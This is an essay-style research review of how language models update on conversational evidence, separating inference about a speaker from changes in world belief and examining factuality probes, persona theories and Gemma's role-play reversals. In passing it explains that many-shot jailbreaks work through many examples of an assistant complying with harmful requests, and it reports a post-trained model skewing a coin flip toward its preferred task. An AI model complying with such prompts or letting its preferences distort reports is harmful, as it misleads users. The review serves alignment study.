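Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) later examined where the errors come from in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Every model they tested expected heads too often before seeing any flips. Telling models without instruction training that a coin was biased had little effect, and they kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing them example flips changed their predictions much more. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors and think the updating itself was broadly sound.

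The updating did favour recent evidence. When the coin's bias changed halfway through 100 flips, the models adapted faster than a standard Bayesian would, and a rule that shrinks the weight of old flips at every step fitted their behaviour better. If each step multiplied the weight by 0.9, for example, a flip from ten steps ago would count for 35% as much as a new one, and all the flips together would never count for more than ten new ones. Bigelow's formula puts no such limit on the total evidence, so the two rules would make very different predictions over a conversation of thousands of words. The coin results also make it somewhat more plausible that extra weight on recent evidence caused some of the oscillation in Gemma's factuality margin.

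*BayesBench* (2026), which also used coins, found that models usually moved in the direction of the evidence, but smaller ones stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became too confident. After seven heads in ten flips, a Bayesian with no prior preference would give heads a probability of 8/12, or 67%. A model that said 95% would have gone well beyond the evidence. This is not yet corruption of world knowledge, because a coin's bias isn't a settled fact about the world, but it does show that even more capable models can update in the right direction and still go too far.

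### The replies of 2025 and 2026

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much these effects worsen predictions. They measure this by how many extra bits a model needs to encode the next observation, compared with an ideal Bayesian. After 256 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011.

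Those figures alone prove little, because after 256 flips, counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule. The comparison after four flips is more informative, because counting alone would give tails a probability of zero after four heads. After four flips, the models' predictions, averaged over different orders, were much closer to the Bayesian answer than to the one from counting.

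The researchers also checked whether the model uses the count. They copied a small part of the activations from a prompt with one set of flips into a prompt with another. At one layer, this recovered about 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying random parts of the same size recovered none. This is better evidence than a curve fit because it links the prediction to a quantity a Bayesian would need.

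They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token sits in the text. Small transformers trained without positional encoding showed no order effect on coin flips. Removing it from a chat model would do more harm than good, since word order usually matters. When they reset the positions in a task where the first example was the important one, Qwen's errors rose sharply.

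However, order can matter quite a lot when the evidence is text, depending on the model. On factual questions with several passages of evidence, averaging predictions over different orders of the passages improved Qwen's predictions by about 0.10 nats of log probability per token, or about 11% more probability on the right token. The improvement for Llama was less than a tenth as large.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give the strongest evidence that transformers can approximate Bayesian prediction. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences from known families, so they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. They also calculated how an ideal Bayesian would respond to tests outside the training conditions. In one test, they scrambled the token labels so that the sequences no longer fitted the training family. The ideal Bayesian's calculated permanent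 extra loss was 2.24 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.31.

In that test, even the ideal Bayesian never recovers, however much text it is given, because its hypotheses don't include the truth. So a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly could keep making bad predictions about an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching a Bayesian's losses does not show that a network computes a posterior. For language models trained on the web, nobody can write down the true family of sources, so nobody can calculate the ideal prediction.

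A network's computation may look quite unlike a list of hypotheses with probabilities. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3–4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples. The models store the category of each example at the position of its label. When a new sentence arrives, attention heads match its category to the stored ones and copy the corresponding labels. This is a lookup, but its output can still approximate what inference would give.

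To test what happens to prior knowledge, they gave the models twelve examples in which labels such as "animal" and "food" were swapped. They then compared the results with those for normal labels to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the words' ordinary meanings. The examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the meanings 2.2 to 2.7, so under the swapped labels the two nearly cancelled and the models were close to undecided. The effect of the meanings came mostly from parts of the network outside the lookup. The ordinary meanings were still active and competing with the context, although the answers alone might have suggested that the models had lost them. The test concerns word meanings rather than facts such as whether chakras exist, but it is a clear case of an answer shifting while the underlying knowledge remains.

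### Which hidden cause?

The theory is therefore right in a loose sense. Models use their context as evidence about something hidden, and their predictions shift roughly as that evidence accumulates. But in Xie's formula, c can be anything that helps to predict text, including a topic, format, task or author. The theory gives no general way to tell which of these a particular transcript has changed.

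In the swapped-label experiments, a model that learns to label good financial news "Negative" has fairly obviously inferred a labelling rule, not changed its view of whether rising profits are good. The examples about the meaning of life are more ambiguous. The model might have inferred that the speaker is a nihilist, that the exercise calls for nihilistic answers, or that life has no meaning. The same S-shaped curve could describe all three, because the researchers estimate the prior and the strength of the evidence from the model's answers.

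The last possibility is especially hard to assess because the questions ask whether the model would say a given statement, which is a question about the speaker. A correlation of 0.98 on such questions does not measure the model's credence about the world.

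## Learning about the speaker and learning about the world

To tell a changed view of the speaker from a changed view of the world, we have to split the hidden concept c into two variables. One is the speaker, s, which covers what the person producing the text believes, what they want and whether they are sincere. The other is the state of the world, w, such as whether chakras exist. The formula from the general theory of in-context learning then becomes

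p(y | x) = Σ p(y | s, w, x) p(s, w | x), summed over speakers s and states of the world w.

Summing p(s, w | x) over speakers gives the world credence, p(w | x), and summing it over states of the world gives the probability of each speaker, p(s | x).

Learning about the speaker and learning about the world affect each other, because what people say depends on both. A surprising claim could mean that the world is different from what the listener expected, or that the speaker is unreliable. For the chakras transcript, the question is how much Gemma's representation of the world changed and how much its representation of the speaker did.

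### Authors who disagree

A model can learn to infer who wrote a text even when its training data doesn't label the authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an invented encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small LSTM to predict them.

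The network learned to tell the authors apart. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of a new article. Most articles the network generated were coherent, with 31% fitting an A-type author and 33% a B-type. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, so the inferred author also influenced what it wrote.

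Andreas concludes that a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs need not, as a whole, believe anything, and that beliefs exist only for the author it is modelling at the time. If that were true of Gemma, it would have no knowledge of the world for a conversation to corrupt.

But the encyclopedia is a special case, because nothing makes its A-type propositions true and its B-type ones false, so keeping track of the truth would not help the network predict anything. People who write on the web, by contrast, write about the same world, and facts about it explain much of what they agree on.

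In another of Andreas's examples, a model's text contains both a character's belief and the fact. The prompt describes Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber and has never seen this done. A version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect. This is only one example, and Andreas chose it.

### Role-play and persona selection

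Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. In their account, the opening instructions outline the character a chatbot plays, and the conversation then fills in or overwrites that outline. The model starts with a distribution over possible characters rather than a single one, and this distribution narrows as the dialogue continues.

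Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes/no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot never settled on one object, so if the player regenerates that last reply, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot has no true voice beneath the characters it plays and is "role-play all the way down". In their view, it therefore can't assert a falsehood in good faith, though it can play a character who does. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the reigning champions, they describe it as playing a knowledgeable person in 2018.

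I think the example also shows that the role-play view needs to include world knowledge. The character is supposed to be well informed, but the model can play it only as well as its own knowledge allows, and the answer is wrong because the model's information is out of date.

Marks and colleagues draw a related distinction using a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may have the figure wrong. The sentence on the page is the same. (They also allow that the line might serve some other purpose, such as carrying a coded message.)

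The persona selection model treats training an assistant as inference about a character. Pre-training gives the language model a distribution over characters. Each post-training example then raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. The persona selection model explains many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, which on this account are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

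What a model states as fact can change with the character it plays. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. They also imagine a model that developers have trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Bob's denial is honest, even though the model playing him still contains that information.

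Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, summarise the idea these theories share, which is that a model infers something about the agent behind a text and that this inferred state affects what the model writes next. They also trained probes for deception and sycophancy on directions that separate different characters. In two small Llama models, these probes usually transferred between datasets better than probes trained on the raw activations. This modestly supports the shared idea, but it does not show how far a transcript should change a model's estimate of the world.

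### A speaker who makes absurd claims

A small calculation shows how the two estimates can change by different amounts. Suppose one speaker in ten is credulous, and each claim is absurd enough to start with a probability of 0.01. A reliable speaker asserts such a claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A credulous speaker asserts it with probability 0.9 either way.

The chance that a reliable speaker asserts a given absurd claim is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.059. For a credulous speaker it is 0.9. Hearing one such claim therefore multiplies the odds that the speaker is credulous by 0.9/0.059, or about 15. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 15:9, a probability of 0.63.

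The claim also becomes more probable, but only because the speaker might be reliable. Its probability rises to 0.0095/0.059, or 0.16, if the speaker is reliable and stays at 0.01 if the speaker is credulous. Weighting these by the new probabilities of the two kinds of speaker gives an overall probability of 0.37 × 0.16 + 0.63 × 0.01, or 0.066.

The table continues the calculation as the same speaker makes further absurd claims, each on a different subject.

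| Absurd claims so far | Probability that the speaker is credulous | Credence in the first claim | Chance that the speaker asserts the next absurd claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.066 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.010 | 0.90 |

Credence in the first claim rises and then falls back, although the speaker never retracts it. The later claims are unrelated to the first and affect it only by reducing trust in the speaker. After three claims, the listener is almost certain about the speaker and has returned to the original view of the world, but the probability the listener gives to another absurd claim has risen from 0.14 to 0.90. Anyone who saw only the listener's predictions of the next words might think that the listener had come to believe the claims.

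If two independent speakers, both known to be reliable, assert the same absurd claim, each assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99 and then to 361:99, so credence rises to 0.16 and then to 0.78, and the listener should end up believing the claim. If the two speakers are instead strangers, each with the usual one-in-ten chance of being credulous, each assertion multiplies the odds by only 7, and credence reaches 0.33. That is still far higher than a single speaker could raise it by making one wild claim after another.

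People seem to reason in roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, gave participants expected or surprising claims from sources with good or bad credentials. One surprising claim, attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, was that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Participants considered how surprising a claim was when judging its source, and how reliable the source was when deciding how much weight to give the claim.

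The same model shows why a text predictor would keep track of the truth. If a claim has a prior of 0.5, a stranger has a 0.54 chance of asserting it. Once one stranger has done so, credence in the claim rises to 0.875, and the chance that an unrelated stranger will also assert it rises to 0.84. The only link between the two strangers is the world they both describe, so a predictor that estimates what is true will predict the second one better. Andreas's encyclopedia had no such link. However, strangers also agree when they share a misconception, so a variable learned this way might partly track common opinion.

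### Defining the rival explanations

Speaker inference is a change in p(s | x), the probabilities of the possible speakers. In the example, the probability of a credulous speaker rises from 0.10 to 0.997.

A warranted belief change is a change in world credence that goes as far as the evidence supports. The rise to 0.066 after one absurd claim and the fall back to 0.010 after three are both warranted. The rise to 0.78 after two reliable witnesses is warranted even if both are wrong, because warrant depends on the evidence, not on whether the claim is true.

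Corruption is a shift in credence about the world beyond what the transcript warrants. How much the transcript warrants depends on how common we assume credulous speakers are, and reasonable people could disagree about that. But a model that gave the first claim a probability of 0.5 after three absurd claims from one speaker would be a clear case of corruption, because given the example's figures for reliable speakers, even a listener who was certain that the speaker was reliable would give it only 0.16.

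Both explanations can be true of the same conversation, and an error about the speaker can cause an error about the world. Suppose a model fails to connect the three claims and treats each one as coming from a reliable speaker. Its overestimate of the speaker's reliability will corrupt its estimate of the world, raising its credence in each claim to 0.16 when it should be about 0.010.

We can't tell these cases apart from the model's answers alone. It may answer "Yes" to a question about chakras because it is predicting what a believer would say, because good evidence has changed its estimate of whether the claim is true, or because that estimate has moved without good evidence. An answer can also change when the model's estimates of the speaker and the world have not. If the chance of asserting a claim is 0.59, the model will assert it on some runs and not on others, and a developer can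 force a reply to begin with "Yes". Telling the cases apart requires varying who speaks next while keeping the transcript the same.

These definitions don't require a model to have beliefs in the full human sense. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses "belief" as shorthand for what truth probes and a model's behaviour under questioning reveal. "Credence" here can likewise mean just the estimate of the world that the model would use to predict any well-informed, honest speaker.

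### Hard cases

Fiction involves at least two speakers, an author and a character. What a character says is good evidence about the character but poor evidence about the author's beliefs, and usually even poorer evidence about the world. After a story about people living inside the sun, a model should therefore predict that the characters will keep talking about their home, but it should not assign a higher probability to anyone living there. Lampinen and colleagues found that stories had a small effect in Gemma, which fits this.

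Framing also matters in training. Marks and colleagues discuss models that develop broadly harmful traits after training on insecure code, an effect that disappears when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Still, reading fiction sometimes justifies changing beliefs about the world, since a careful historical novel can be a decent guide to what people ate.

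Quotation makes it hard to attribute a claim to the right person. If a user pastes in a leaflet about crystal healing and asks for a summary, the leaflet's author probably believes in crystals, but the user may not. A model that wrongly took the user for a believer would be mistaken about the speaker, but its knowledge of the world would not be corrupted. Quotation can also make one source look like several. If two websites copy the same press release from a reliable source, the second copy adds no evidence, so credence should stay at 0.16. A model that counted both as independent evidence would reach 0.78, which is far more than the evidence supports, even though the source is reliable.

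A sarcastic assertion is evidence against the claim. Suppose a sarcastic speaker asserts a claim with probability 0.05 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. Hearing the claim then divides its odds by 19. If the speaker is equally likely to be sarcastic or sincere, the two effects cancel, and hearing the claim should not change the listener's credence. Collins and colleagues describe a model of testimony, by Olsson and Angere, that allows for speakers whose assertions are evidence of the opposite, such as a used-car dealer who insists that one car is better than another. A model that adjusts to opposite day has likewise made an inference about the speaker, specifically about their sincerity.

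We might also make the opposite mistake and treat a reasonable change as corruption. If a sincere pharmacologist explains that a common drug damages the liver, a model's credence should rise, perhaps by a lot. But in a chat, the evidence is text in which someone claims to be a pharmacologist. Anyone can type that, so a model that believed every self-described expert would be easy to corrupt. If half of the people who claim to be pharmacologists are credulous speakers, their assertion about the drug multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 19.

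The definitions start to fail for moral questions with no agreed answer, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. A model can still infer what the speaker believes, since people's moral views are fairly predictable from what else they say. But there is no agreed fact for the model to have a credence in, and no agreed measure of how much an argument should shift its answer. If a model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes" during a conversation, it may have responded to a good argument or merely given in to pressure. Researchers can measure the change and check whether it depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments, but they can't call it corruption without first choosing a moral standard.

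### Rational for what purpose?

Suppose that speaker inference fully explains the reversals, and that the model's estimate of the world is intact. A user who asks about chakras after the role-play still gets a false answer. The objection can be set out in steps:

1. Training on prediction favours whatever probabilities best match the text that comes next, whether or not that text is true.
2. After several absurd claims from one speaker, another absurd claim is likely to come next.
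3. A model that expects one is therefore making a good prediction, and its estimate of the world may be perfectly accurate.
4. People ask an assistant a factual question to learn what is true, not to find out what a previous speaker would have said.
5. So an update can be rational for predicting text and still be unwanted in an assistant.

The steps about prediction are hard to dispute for a model that has only had pre-training. A predictor's loss on a piece of text, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave that text. If a model still gave the fourth absurd claim a probability of 0.01, its loss would be 6.6 bits when the speaker made the claim, compared with about 0.15 bits for a model that had inferred who was speaking.

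Post-training makes this less certain, because it rewards replies for qualities other than being likely. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes, and had it continue the message. The model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which would bring the preferred task, and 1% to "tails". Across variants of this experiment, the pre-trained version typically put both at around 50%. Nothing in the message is evidence about how the coin landed. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into text it isn't supposed to be writing. Whichever is right, we can't assume every shift in a post-trained model reflects good prediction.

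The premise about what people want from an assistant also has exceptions. Someone may ask about chakras during a role-play and want an answer in character. But if the user has stopped role-playing, the objection seems right to me. Even if an update was rational for prediction, it doesn't follow that the assistant should have made it.

One reply is that the Assistant is also one of the speakers a model infers. In a chat, the model is predicting the Assistant's next words, and post-training has made the Assistant a character who tells the truth. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a model playing a knowledgeable assistant stays in character by naming Paris as the capital of France. A user's absurd claims are evidence about the user, so a good predictor of the Assistant would keep reporting the truth, and the two purposes would no longer conflict.

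This works well when only the user makes the claims, but in the chakras transcript the Assistant makes them too. Suppose a model's prior probability that the Assistant is credulous is one in a million. Each absurd claim the Assistant makes multiplies the odds by about 15, so the probability is 45% after five claims and 93% after six. Real claims overlap, so the change would take more claims than this, but a strong prior only delays it.

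There is also evidence that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in the activation space of three models that separates the default Assistant from many other characters. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations that pushed a model to reflect on its own workings, or that involved emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move it away. Steering a model far enough away from that end often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The consciousness and chakras transcripts have a lot in common with these results, although the study used Gemma 2, not Gemma 3.

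Unlike an outside observer, an assistant has a reason to discount its own earlier words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without knowing, so it picks at random. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it will become certain that the prize is in the box it picked, even though the correct probability is still one half.

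Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat its own outputs as interventions. It can learn from their consequences, but the outputs themselves carry no information about the hidden facts that would have guided an expert. Suppose the assistant in the worked example produces an absurd claim by chance. If it treats the claim as someone else's testimony, the chance of a second absurd claim rises from 0.14 to 0.59, and its credence in the first rises from 0.010 to 0.066. If it treats the claim as its own output, neither should change.

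To do this, a model would need to recognise its own text, and there is evidence that post-trained models can. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. They also had the post-trained version write and read text as various characters, and its entropy was lowest when it did both as the default Assistant. So these models seem to treat the Assistant differently from other speakers.

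But a model that recognises its own text doesn't necessarily discount it. Lower entropy means that a model continues its own text with more confidence, which could make it stick to a bad claim more firmly. Gemma shows little sign of discounting, since its verdicts on consciousness reversed even when it had written the replies itself. However, the user's messages alone may have caused that reversal.

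## What a factuality direction tracks

Researchers infer a language model's world credence from a probe's score because they can't read it directly. The inference works only if the factuality direction encodes truth, but several other properties could produce the same scores.

### Properties that coincide in ordinary training data

A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones could encode whether an answer is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the situation calls for it, or how plausible it is, meaning how closely it resembles what people usually write.

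Most probes are trained on short questions answered by a truthful assistant, where these properties nearly always coincide. If a user asks whether sound can travel through a vacuum, "No" is true, the Assistant believes it, it is the appropriate answer in context, and it appears in textbooks. More questions like this can't show which property the probe tracks.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let t be +1 if an answer is true and −1 if it is false, and let b be +1 or −1 depending on whether the speaker believes it. Suppose the model encodes both and the probe's score mixes them:

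score = λt + (1 − λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1.

In the training data t = b, so the score equals t for any λ. If the speaker believes a falsehood, t = −1 and b = +1, so the score is 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.3, the falsehood scores +0.4 and counts as factual, even though the model's encoding of truth hasn't changed.

The table shows which answer would score as factual under three of the readings, assuming that the model's estimate of the world stays intact.

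| Situation | Probe tracks truth | Probe tracks the speaker's belief | Probe tracks the answer the situation calls for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question to the Assistant | Right | Right | Right |
| Opposite day | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Character with a private false belief, free to voice it or not | Right | Wrong | Either |
| Chakras role-play | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

If plausibility means how often people write something, it can't explain a reversal, because that frequency doesn't depend on the transcript. Plausibility given the transcript can explain one, but it is hard to distinguish from the answer that the situation calls for.

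Von Klinski and colleagues built tests to distinguish tracking truth from tracking other properties. In one, the context contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model comes to expect another false answer. In another, the instructions describe a character who privately holds a false belief and may or may not voice it. For example, Nora thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. The bracket-formatting test described earlier distinguishes truth from following instructions. Each of the eight probes they took from earlier work failed at least one test. The probes differed mainly in their training data.

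The researchers' own probe passed all three, so these models contain some direction that tracks truth even when a rival property conflicts with it. The probe in the Gemma study may not have found such a direction, because its training data never separated truth from what the speaker believes.

### Truthful sources as a cluster

A model that learns only to predict text has no obvious need for a factuality direction. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an early explanation, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Training text comes from many sources, some mostly reliable, such as the US Centers for Disease Control, and some not, such as the conspiracy site InfoWars. No source is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting sources that are reliable on different subjects. Joshi and colleagues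 suggest that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can use those features to group the sources, infer which group a new text belongs to, and continue the text in a way typical of that group.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the activations at the question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% means no missed cases or false alarms. It did no better than guessing when given only the activations from the standard instruction, and it improved as the model processed more of the question.

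A 65% score is modest, but this probe had no answer to compare with the facts, so it must have used something about the question. The researchers suggest the question's style or a false presupposition in it. The result shows that a model can carry information about whether its answer will be true before it gives one, which a more accurate probe on finished answers couldn't show.

They also trained Alpaca further on some of the questions and tested it on 164 others. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful responses from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model couldn't have learned the test answers during this training. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. A quarter of the training data worked about as well as all of it, which suggests that the training adjusted something the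 model already had.

However, "No" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve its score by learning to reject whatever a question presupposes. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. There is therefore better evidence that a general tendency towards falsehood transfers than that a general tendency towards truth does.

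In a more controlled experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic from invented sources. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. The trained models correctly predicted which meaning a source would give to an operator they had never seen that source use.

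Whichever source was speaking, probes could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it replied. Accuracy was 92–100% for the true answer and 79–96% for the false one, far above the accuracy for an unrelated operation. The small model apparently computed both answers and then selected one to suit the source. If Gemma works the same way, a factuality probe might reverse because the selection changed, even though the right answer was still present in the activations. But this was a four-layer network that received each source's name as a label, so the result shows only that a model can work this way.

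### One truth bit for a whole text

The persona hypothesis leaves open how much superficial style matters. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require stylistic clues. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

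They reduce this to texts made of two subject–attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris; Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise, so a single hidden bit, T, determines whether the whole text is true. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair to infer T, and therefore whether to rely on its memory for the second.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible attributes and half of the texts are true. A model that ignores T gives the correct second attribute a probability of just over 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, for an average loss of 5.99 bits. A model that uses T loses nothing on true texts and 10 bits on false ones, where it can only guess, for an average of 5 bits. The saving is 0.99 bits. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

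H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, so training gives little incentive to track truth if nearly all text is true. In the experiments, a one-layer transformer trained with ρ at 0.99 memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and a direction separating true texts from false ones still emerged abruptly after about 7,500. At ρ = 0.999, the direction also emerged but took longer.

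In the simplest version of the network, the direction arises from how tokens' contributions to a running average combine. "France" contributes "plus Paris, minus France" and "Paris" contributes "plus France, minus Paris", so the contributions of a true pair cancel. After "France, Rome", the total is "plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy, minus Rome". Nothing cancels, so the activation vector is longer than after a true pair.

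Layer normalisation, a standard step, then rescales every vector to the same length, which shrinks the other entries more in the longer vector. If all the contributions have strength 1, the entry that marks the token's position comes out at 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one, and a linear probe can detect this difference. After a true first pair, the rescaling also makes the network more confident in its memorised answer to the second pair.

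Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that layer normalisation creates the direction in Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, where the truth signal built up gradually over many layers. The circuit therefore shows one way that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but larger models probably produce one differently.

The evidence that truth clusters in real text is thin. The researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2.1% of the event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labelling schemes of this kind usually mark an event as false when the article says it didn't happen, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would contain a "false" event. The result may therefore show that denials cluster, rather than falsehoods.

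A test on Llama 3 8B is more informative. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks, after either two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The false sentences cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55. Steering the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones partly reversed this drop. The direction therefore seems to affect how much the model relies on its stored knowledge. But every sentence was about languages, so the model may have inferred only that the text is unreliable about languages, rather than in general.

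### Why one bit is not enough

On both accounts, the factuality direction may encode an inference about the source. Joshi and colleagues' variable represents which group of sources a text resembles, and T is a property of a whole text. A probe trained on isolated statements can't distinguish a false claim from an unreliable text, because the claim is the whole text. When a long transcript precedes the claim, the claim's truth and the text's reliability can diverge.

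The toy circuit also shows that the two need different information. The network computes T by comparing the text with a stored fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France". T can change from one text to the next while the stored fact stays the same.

This is weaker support for the speaker-inference explanation of Gemma's reversals than it looks, because a single bit for whether the text is reliable predicts the wrong pattern. Suppose the chakras role-play had raised Gemma's probability that the text was unreliable to 1. If unreliable texts contain random answers, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' setup, Gemma should have scored about 50% on the chakras questions, but it scored zero. If unreliable texts systematically contain wrong answers, its score on general facts should have collapsed too, as it did on opposite day. But Lampinen and colleagues found that both that score and the factuality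 margin on generic questions held up.

A speaker-specific set of beliefs fits much better. In place of T, each speaker s has a list b₁(s), b₂(s), b₃(s), … with one entry for each claim. Someone who believes in chakras has mistaken entries for chakras and correct ones for the speed of sound. Such lists are harder to learn, because T has two values while n yes/no claims allow 2ⁿ lists. A predictor can learn them only if beliefs are correlated in groups, so that belief in chakras makes belief in astrology more likely but is little evidence about beliefs in arithmetic.

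Small models can learn a crude way to fill in a speaker's beliefs, which is to generalise from the most similar speaker. In another version of Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, each source was right about some operators and wrong about others, so there was no truthful group. When the model had to predict how the most truthful new source would use an unfamiliar operator, it chose the false meaning, which the most similar source in training had used.

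The Gemma results don't rule out an intermediate possibility, a single "credulous" bit. Unreliable sources often repeat popular misconceptions but rarely get basic science wrong, so such a bit could reverse answers about chakras without changing those about the speed of sound. It would predict errors about vaccines or the moon landing after the chakras role-play more strongly than a list of specifically spiritual beliefs would. The generic questions can't distinguish these explanations because they covered basic science and the model's identity.

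Some claims are indeed easier to shift than others, even when a model seems equally sure of them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

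γ(P) = the share of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief,

where x ranges over every claim that the model doesn't reject. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and apply a probe to its activations.

Across 12 models, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A probe's score on a claim in isolation therefore does not fully predict how the model's belief in that claim will change over a conversation.

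Gemma's beliefs about chakras may have been fragile, since it made mistakes about them even before the role-play. Fragility could explain why these beliefs moved further than its beliefs about sound, but not why the answers to all the chakras questions ended up on the wrong side. A belief that was only weakened would leave a model guessing. The stability measure comes from a probe too, and "given x" could lead a model to represent what someone who accepts x would say.

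### Objections to reading a score as a belief

Some critics doubt that probes measure belief even in short contexts. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2024 that there was still no lie detector for language models. They found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France should reject "Paris is not in France". A score that rises for both sentences may reflect only that the model associates Paris with France.

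Later work weakened this objection. Ying and colleagues credit Bürger and colleagues with showing that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, which explains the failures on negation. A single direction fitted only to affirmative statements can miss the part that also applies to negated ones. But even a better direction shows only that the model encodes something correlated with truth on the statements tested. Calling it a belief requires evidence about how the score behaves when truth no longer correlates with the features that usually accompany it, and about whether the model uses the information.

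Probes that learn without labels, such as contrast-consistent search, have a different problem. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the method's requirement of consistent, opposite scores for a question's two answers equally well. During the chakras role-play, for example, "the answer that this believer would give" applies to exactly one of the two answers, so it meets the requirement as well as truth does. Labels prevent a probe from learning such a feature instead of truth, but only for the kinds of case that appear in the training data.

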